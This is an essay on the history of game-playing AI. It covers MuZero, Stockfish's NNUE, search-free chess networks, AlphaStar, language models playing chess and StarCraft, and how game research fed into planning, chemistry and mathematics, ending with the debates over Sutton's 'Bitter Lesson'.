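MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search on learned lists of numbers instead of board positions. To consider move A followed by move B, it uses one learned function twice to compute the list after each move, then another to predict the value and good next moves from the final list. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the lists can leave out any details of the board that do not affect these.

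MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games without having their rules. RTS planners had depended on handwritten models, but MuZero showed that a program could learn a model good enough for search. However, Atari games allow at most 18 actions at a time, far fewer than the combinations of actions available to a StarCraft army.

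### Why alpha-beta survived

After AlphaZero, alpha-beta seemed likely to disappear from top-level chess. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. In 2020 it won a 200-game final against Stockfish, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. Only 26 games had a winner, so the score means Leela won 19 and lost seven. At the time, Stockfish still used an evaluation function written by hand.

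In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design Yu Nasu invented for shogi in 2018. Leela's network is too slow for alpha-beta, which has to score millions of positions a second. NNUE is fast because most moves change only a few of its inputs. The first version had about 41,000 inputs for each side, one for each combination of the king's square, another piece and that piece's square. At most 30 were active at once. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for its new one, much as it updates a position's Zobrist number. It then fully recalculates only the small layers that follow. A king move takes longer because it changes all of that side's inputs.

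Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network trained on millions of positions that the program had already scored with a moderate-depth search. Like Samuel's program, the network learned to estimate the score a search would return without doing the search. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that the network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed but made the program at least 80 rating points stronger. Stockfish's developers said that the first release with NNUE typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version.

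Stockfish has won every season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) since mid-2020. In the final of Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026, it beat Reckless 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with NNUE. Leela lost the previous final 57½–42½ and did not reach this one.

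Stockfish (2026) describes version 19, released in September, as up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Version 19's network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. The best alpha-beta program therefore gets much of its chess knowledge from a program of AlphaZero's type, but it uses that knowledge in a much faster search.

### Chess without search

A program could also choose its move directly from a network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable weights) to predict how good each legal move was. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then compared programs in a tournament:

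| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | 1620 |
| AlphaZero's value network, looking one ply ahead | 1853 |
| Search-free network | 2299 |
| AlphaZero with 400 search steps per move | 2502 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per position | 2706 |

Search added about 650 rating points to AlphaZero's value network. The new network was nearly 450 points stronger than that value network, but still weaker than AlphaZero with a fairly small search. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached 2895, a grandmaster-level rating. Ratings depend on the opponents, and its rating against other programs on Lichess was 2299. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates it at 2682 on another scale, and rates its own search-free network at 2630.

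The network could not detect that a position was about to repeat, because its input was only the current board. In winning positions, it also tended to switch between ways to win without completing any. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's best moves when all of them were clearly winning. Stockfish's labels had taken about 24 years of processor time (15 billion × 0.05 seconds), so the project moved most of the search from play to training.

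Search made an even greater difference in Go. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5185 with search and 3055 without it, slightly below the rating of the version that had beaten Fan Hui. Chess networks have since improved. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a recent Leela network as nearly superhuman without search. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the paper rates that network at 2987 on Lichess's scale.

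A network may also do something like search internally. Jenner and colleagues studied an earlier Leela network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In positions with one clearly best line, they could read the player's move after next from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes this network as having 15 layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can do in sequence. A tree search can continue for as long as the clock allows.

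### How much training replaces how much search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much extra training reduces the search a program needs during play. He trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells. With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength. A hundred times as much training would cut the search to about 1/225, though search cannot fall below one position per move.

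A program is trained once but searches on every move. At Jones's rate, using ten times as much compute for training cuts the search needed to one-fifteenth. The extra training therefore saves compute overall only if the program would otherwise have used nearly ten times its original training compute on play. This favours search for a single championship match and training for a program that millions of people use. Jones measured the rate on small boards, and it may differ in other games.

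Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros later studied Connect Four and another small game, Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They found that playing strength also rose predictably with the size of the network. Their results suggested that the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the best size for the amount of computation used to train them.

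### AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues (2019) described AlphaStar in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its network chose each action from what it had observed, without simulating what might happen next. It was first trained to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players.

In StarCraft, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because they can beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind instead trained a league of programs for 44 days. Three main programs, one for each race, practised against current and past members of the league, playing more often against those that beat them. Other programs, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the league, which the main programs then had to fix.

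The final versions played anonymously on the game's official European server. They earned ratings of 6275 as Protoss, 6048 as Terran and 5835 as Zerg, which placed all three in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. They had to view the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Processing and network delays added about a tenth of a second to their reactions.

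DeepMind had tightened these limits after criticism of an earlier version. In matches announced in January 2019, that version beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. It could see every visible part of the map at once, and during battles it sometimes acted faster and more precisely than any person could. Komincz then beat a version that had to view the map through a camera. He repeatedly dropped a few units into its base, and its whole army kept returning to chase them. Bakuryu had beaten Skynet with a similar trick in 2012.

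Some objections also apply to the final version. Its clicks were precise, while many of a human player's actions are repeated or wasted, so equal action counts do not mean equal control. Each final rating came from only 30 games. Because the program played anonymously and in single games, opponents had little chance to learn its habits, as Levy had learned Cray Blitz's. Although AlphaStar did not plan explicitly, it took many of its strategies from people, both by imitating recorded games and by receiving build orders from those games as targets during training.

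### Language models at chess

Language models learn mainly from text, and most have had no special training in chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average Chess.com player, whose rating is about 611.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models of February 2026 play 40 games of chess against each other. A model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and it lost after four invalid attempts at a move. With the weakest model set at 0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1325, o3 1009, GPT-5.2 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 236. These scores are not on the human rating scale. The weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on. Success at chess did not carry over to poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most and Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

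By October 2026 the best general models had reached the level of strong club players. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against chess engines and rated the results on Lichess's scale. They also tested whether a model's first choice avoided a mistake, which they defined as a move that cut the expected win rate by at least 10%:

| Model | Rating | No mistake in puzzles | No mistake in ordinary positions |
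|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 73.6% |

The median grandmaster's rating on this scale is 2730. With only 32 games each, Gemini's lead over Sol could be luck, but Queen's lead over both is too large to be luck.

The researchers' own model, Queen, combines a small language model with the Leela network rated 2987 and explains its moves in words. To train it, the researchers had it analyse a position and then the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merged these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds of this training raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. This is AlphaZero's cycle of search and training carried out in words, though the researchers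 also used Stockfish to filter out bad moves.

Novaknown reports that without Leela's network the language model rates only 514, the score given to a model that loses all 32 games. But the researchers ran that test before the seven rounds, so 514 should be compared with 1782, not 2697. Leela's network was clearly essential, but Queen doesn't just repeat its choices. In positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different one from Leela 54% of the time.

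### Language models at StarCraft

The evidence for *StarCraft II* is thinner, and most of it comes from games against the built-in AI. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten difficulty levels for this AI. The top three cheat, so level 7 is the strongest that follows the normal rules. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that a small model with extra training in the game won 73% of its games at level 7. The model issued detailed orders itself, whereas an earlier system chose only the strategy and left the rest to scripts.

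In *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their games against a built-in opponent. The researchers paused the game while the models chose their actions, which removed the time pressure that makes RTS games so hard for planners.

Look-ahead has also returned. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) describes an agent that proposes actions, uses a learned model to predict their consequences and then revises them. This raised its win rate by 30% at level 5, 15% at level 6 and 30% at level 7. Like MuZero, the agent tests actions in a learned model before taking them, but its predictions are text rather than lists of numbers.

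None of these systems has shown anything close to AlphaStar's strength. Some of the tests also used old models. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested nothing newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so its results are a poor guide to how the models in the October 2026 chess test would do at StarCraft.

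## What did game research give the rest of AI?

In 1998 five researchers who had worked on game-playing programs publicly discussed, at a conference on practical uses of AI, whether game techniques were useful for anything other than games. Nau (1999) reported in *AI Game-Playing Techniques* that most of them thought games had been a good place to develop ideas, but that several of the most useful ideas had little to do with minimax search.

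Nau chaired the panel, whose other members were Schaeffer, Tesauro, Wilkins and David Fotland, a hardware designer at Hewlett-Packard who had written a Go program. Because they were judging their own field, their complaints are more telling than their praise. Schaeffer was disappointed that playing strength depended so heavily on search depth. This had led researchers to put disproportionate effort into tiny gains in alpha-beta's efficiency, which were of little use elsewhere. Fotland said that search was the smallest part of most game programs, and that most of the work went into knowledge about one game. On either view, most of the effort did not transfer to the rest of AI. Even commercial strategy games such as *Warcraft* and *Civilization* had gained little from the research, and Fotland considered their AI abysmal.

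The panel credited early work on alpha-beta with helping to found the theory of heuristic search, in which a program uses estimates to decide where to look. It also gave examples from planning, data storage and learning.

### From bridge to microwave modules

Nau and Stephen Smith had extended hierarchical task network (HTN) planning for Bridge Baron, and the panel heard that the same techniques were proving useful in manufacturing. Nau and colleagues described the manufacturing system, EDAPS, alongside the bridge program. It planned how to make microwave modules, which are electronic devices used in radar and satellite communications. Much of a module's cost depends on choices made during design, so EDAPS worked out the manufacturing steps while the designer could still change them:

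1. It read the design from the designer's drawing software.
2. It used one stored method for each hole or pocket that a machine had to cut, and other methods to break electrical work such as soldering into a fixed series of steps.
3. It estimated the time, cost and quality of several complete plans and showed the designer the best trade-offs between them.

Like Bridge Baron, EDAPS planned steps in the order someone would carry them out, so it could query the drawing software as it planned. But EDAPS had no opponents or hidden cards to deal with, so it did not need everything Smith and Nau had added for bridge. The first papers on the two systems both date from 1996, which suggests that the researchers developed them side by side rather than adapting a finished bridge technique for manufacturing.

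Nau's group then turned the shared method into two general planners, SHOP and SHOP2. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2004) explains how they work through the example of a traveller who has $20 and wants to reach a park 8 miles away. The planner rejects the walking method, which applies only up to 2 miles. It chooses the taxi method, which requires enough money for the fare of $1.50 + $0.50 × 8 = $5.50, and records that the traveller will have $14.50 left. SHOP2 could also mix the steps of two tasks, which neither SHOP nor Bridge Baron's planner could do.

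At an international planning competition in 2002, SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any other entrant. People had written methods to guide it in each type of problem, which gave it an advantage over planners that received only a description of the problem. By the end of 2004 people had downloaded the two planners more than 2,000 times. Users described these projects, among others:

| User | What the planner did | Stage in 2004 |
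|---|---|---|
| US Naval Research Laboratory | Helped experts plan evacuations, together with a program that reused parts of earlier plans | Tool for human planners |
| US Naval Research Laboratory | Built a plan that fitted a suspected terrorist threat and checked each step against the evidence | Research project |
| LAAS, a French government laboratory | Planned drone flights to find and watch forest fires | Awaiting simulation results |
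| SIFT, a US company | Turned brief requests into detailed commands for reconnaissance drones | Running in simulation |
| Infocraft, a Sri Lankan company | Chose which charcoal to use for making activated carbon | In development |

This is good evidence that the method was useful to researchers outside games, but weaker evidence that people used it routinely. Nau, Au and colleagues noted that most planners in practical use were still written for a single kind of problem, as Bridge Baron's was.

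### Data and learning

For Chinook, Schaeffer had to develop new ways for many computers to store and retrieve information in parallel. Nau reported in *AI Game-Playing Techniques* that these methods were finding use in DNA sequencing by 1998. This is plausible, since both jobs involve searching very large collections of data quickly, and Schaeffer later helped found a biology software company. But Nau named no biological program that used the methods and did not measure how much they helped.

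The case for temporal-difference learning is stronger. The panel listed four kinds of work that Tesauro's backgammon research had inspired:

- scheduling jobs for NASA's space shuttle
- deciding which elevator should answer a call
- assigning radio channels to mobile phones
- running assembly lines

These projects took from TD-Gammon the idea of training an estimate to match a later, better-informed one. They could not reuse its weights, which were only good for backgammon. In Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich's shuttle project, a schedule replaced the board position and a repair to the schedule replaced the move. The program learned to estimate which repairs would lead to a good final schedule. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto trained their elevator controller with a related method in a simulated building.

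The idea of temporal-difference learning goes back to Samuel's checkers program, so in this case a technique began in a game and spread to the rest of AI. TD-Gammon showed that the technique could train a neural network to play backgammon at close to championship level, which gave other researchers a reason to try it.

### Tree search in chemistry and mathematics

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced eight years after the panel met, has had clearer uses outside games than alpha-beta. In 2018 Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller used it to plan how to make chemical compounds. Their program worked backwards from the compound a chemist wanted. Each "move" replaced a molecule with simpler ones that could react to form it, and the search succeeded when it reached ingredients that were already available. Neural networks trained on published reactions suggested the moves and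 rejected implausible ones.

The program found routes for almost twice as many molecules as a traditional search method and was 30 times faster. In a blind comparison, chemists on average rated its routes as highly as published ones. Its method closely resembled the one used in Go, with a network proposing moves and a tree search testing them, but there was no opponent.

DeepMind reused even more of AlphaZero in AlphaTensor, which it announced in 2022. AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with as few individual multiplications as possible. DeepMind turned this into a single-player game in which each move added a multiplication and the aim was to finish in the fewest moves. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49.

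AlphaProof, another DeepMind program based on AlphaZero, treated steps in a mathematical proof as moves and used proof-checking software to enforce the rules. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Chemistry, matrix multiplication and formal proof are easier to turn into games than most practical problems because a program can list the possible moves and automatically check whether it has succeeded.

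### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. A month after Kasparov's defeat, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport* that programmers had cared too much about winning tournaments. He wrote that geneticists would mainly have produced "very fast fruit flies" if they had likewise bred them for racing.

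McCarthy described three things that people do and that he thought programs would need for harder problems:

- **Choosing moves.** People consider only promising moves. Early programs did too, but their successors examined nearly everything.
- **Reusing reasons.** An early Soviet program ignored some moves if similar ones had failed in a parallel position, unless something had changed that might rescue them. Later programs rejected the same moves millions of times.
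- **Dividing the board.** People often analyse the two sides of the board separately, then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the position as a whole.

To show why dividing the board matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 × 32 squares. People would play almost as well as before, but programs could not search deeply. If the wider board had 140 legal moves instead of 35, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering could search only six plies with the computation it now needs for ten.

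He accepted that examining every move had made chess programs stronger, because early programs sometimes discarded good moves. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical computers, so that programmers could win only with better ideas.

Later programs support part of McCarthy's case. He was right that champion-level play was possible with far less computing than Deep Blue used, and both alpha-beta programs and AlphaZero again select which moves to examine. Ginsberg's partition search applies one proven result to many similar deals, reusing reasons much as McCarthy wanted. But McCarthy thought that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player without any hand-written method for dividing it, though its network may have learned something similar.

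StarCraft competitions had the same problem as chess tournaments. A bot with one fixed strategy could win without solving the planning problems Michael Buro had hoped people would work on.

### Did chess crowd out other research?

The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, took the comparison with genetics further. Fruit flies were convenient for studying inheritance, so that subject flourished while the study of embryos received less attention. Ensmenger argued that chess similarly drew AI researchers towards deep search and away from methods with wider uses.

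In his account, researchers favored chess over other games partly because of its culture. Chess already had a standard notation, a rating system, tournaments and a large collection of published games, so programmers could easily test a change and show progress. The basic search was also simple. Peter Jennings's Microchess, written in 1976, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Few researchers in other areas of AI could show such steady improvement in the 1970s, when funding was falling.

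Ensmenger blamed minimax for this narrowing, but the selective programs of Bernstein and Greenblatt used minimax too. Most programmers gave up selecting which moves to search. Ensmenger also overstated the benefit of processing power when he wrote that performance scaled linearly with it. By the usual rule of thumb, a program had to double its speed for each gain of 100 rating points, and Heinz later found that searching deeper brought diminishing benefits.

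It is harder to judge whether chess crowded out better research, because nobody knows what the same people would otherwise have done. Chess research did not always attract funding. In the 1970s McCarthy told an official at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates would help with recognising complex patterns in general. The official accepted the argument but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

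Schaeffer defended games more strongly than his remarks at the panel suggest. He considered the success of brute-force search one of the field's main results. He also thought game programmers had publicised their techniques so poorly that researchers in other areas had reinvented many of them. Regular competitions, held in computer chess since 1970, spread to theorem proving, language processing and planning, where SHOP2 became well known.

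Ensmenger's most serious charge was that computer chess produced little theory and had no "second act". Geneticists had found a new use for fruit flies by studying population change in wild ones, whereas chess programmers kept pursuing tournament wins. This was a reasonable judgement in 2011, but chess has since had a second act. Researchers have used it to compare search with learning and to look for signs of planning inside a neural network, neither of which depends on winning tournaments. After AlphaZero, Kasparov wrote that the dominance of machines had not ended the game's role as a laboratory for studying thought.

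### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher on temporal-difference learning, drew a more general conclusion from chess and Go. He argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge into a program. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation. He expected this to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it always becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could use almost any amount of computation.

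He found the same pattern in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, where learned features replaced designed ones. He concluded that researchers should give programs ways to discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

People often reduce the chess example to brute force beating knowledge, as Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) does. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who called himself an interested outsider, replied that Deep Blue was a triumph of both. Its search was enormous, but many of the features it evaluated came from expert knowledge. The other games in the dispute are similarly mixed:

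| Game | Evidence for Sutton | Evidence against a simple version of his claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Full-width search overtook early selective programs, and learned evaluation later replaced hand-written rules | Deep Blue's builders spent most of their time before the 1997 match on its chess knowledge |
| Checkers | Learned weights eventually matched five years of hand tuning | Chinook won its title with weights set by hand |
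| Bridge | GIB's search found endings that nobody had described to it, and later networks learned to bid | GIB relied on thousands of bidding rules |
| RTS games | AlphaStar reached the top level through large-scale learning | Scripts often beat planners before that, and AlphaStar first learned from people's games |

Most of the evidence against the simple version comes from earlier programs, as Sutton would expect, since he agreed that knowledge helps in the short term. Nielsen objected that a claim about what works "ultimately" doesn't help a researcher decide what to do for the next five or ten years. He guessed that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which is very likely because the computers of the time could not have trained it well.

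The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning systems shift human work to designing the network, choosing how to train it and preparing the data. Networks that label pictures, for instance, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks wanted to count everything a system requires, including human effort, electricity and equipment.

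Later game programs support his point about human work. People designed Stockfish's neural network to be fast enough for alpha-beta search, and AlphaStar's developers had to devise a league of training opponents. However, methods are easier to reuse than hand-written rules about a game. Deep Blue's rule about rooks behind pawns is useful only in chess, while AlphaZero's designers used one method for three games and MuZero's extended it to dozens more.

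Brooks also expected the cost of training and slower improvement in computer chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but so far they have not. By October 2026, general language models played chess as well as strong club players, though nobody had programmed them with rules for evaluating positions. Human knowledge was still essential, but the models learned it from what people wrote, including about chess, instead of having programmers write it in.

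### Does winning a game show general ability?

Many early AI researchers expected a strong chess program to reveal something about intelligence as a whole. Ensmenger quotes Herbert Simon's view that whoever built one would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum traces this attitude to a Western philosophical tradition that valued logic and problem-solving above physical, emotional and social skills. A person needs many abilities to become good at chess, so researchers could easily assume a machine would need them too.

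Deep Blue showed that it does not, since the machine could do nothing but play chess. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping wings. (Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but the article he cites appeared in 1996, the year before.)

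Even experts were poor at predicting the result. Drew McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence, admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that after the 1996 match he had told his students computers would not challenge the best players for many years, a prediction that proved wrong a year later.

The opposite mistake is to treat a game as a test of someone's argument about AI. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and he lost. They enjoyed his loss, but as Ensmenger points out, it had no bearing on his wider criticism of AI.

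A win is better evidence of general ability when the same method also works on other problems without much redesign. AlphaZero's chess results are better evidence than Deep Blue's because the same method also learned Go and shogi. But AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, and its chess network could not play Go, so the results showed only that the learning method was general.

Language models come closer to the second, because one model can play chess, write software and answer questions. But a high score in one game doesn't reliably predict a high score in another. In the February 2026 tests, the best chess model lost money at poker.

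### Would a real problem have been a better start?

An audience member at the 1998 panel asked whether the researchers should have started with practical problems instead of games. The panelists gave two main answers. The first was that games had caught their imagination, motivated them to do the work, and drawn far more public attention. The second was that practical problems contain so many details that researchers can spend huge amounts of time on matters unrelated to research, while a game is small enough that they can concentrate on an idea.

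The first answer explains why people chose games but doesn't show that games were the better choice. The second has more support, though EDAPS is a partial counterexample, because its builders worked directly on a manufacturing problem at about the same time as the bridge program was developed. It helped that their case was easy. A microwave module's base has a simple shape, so each hole or pocket usually corresponds to one machining operation. Planning is much harder for complicated parts, where the order of the cuts and the way a machine holds the part can affect the rest of the plan.

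Games also make it easier to measure progress. Smith and his colleagues could compare two versions of Bridge Baron by having them play the same 1,000 deals and counting the wins. Comparing two manufacturing planners as clearly would have required many designs and reliable figures for the cost of each plan. Scores let researchers find out quickly whether an idea works at all, although a good score does not guarantee a useful technique, as Schaeffer's complaint about alpha-beta shows.

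Game research has also borrowed ideas from the rest of AI. HTN planning existed for about 20 years before a program using it won a bridge championship, and Ginsberg took part of GIB's method from programs that schedule factory work. Several researchers worked on both games and other areas of AI.

The panelists suggested games whose techniques might transfer better than those of chess: Go, poker, video war games, games whose rules change from one contest to the next, and robot football, which also involves vision and movement. Go was a good choice because, as they said, traditional search did not seem to be enough for it, so programmers had to find another method. Coulom introduced a tree search for Go that Segler and his colleagues later used in chemistry.
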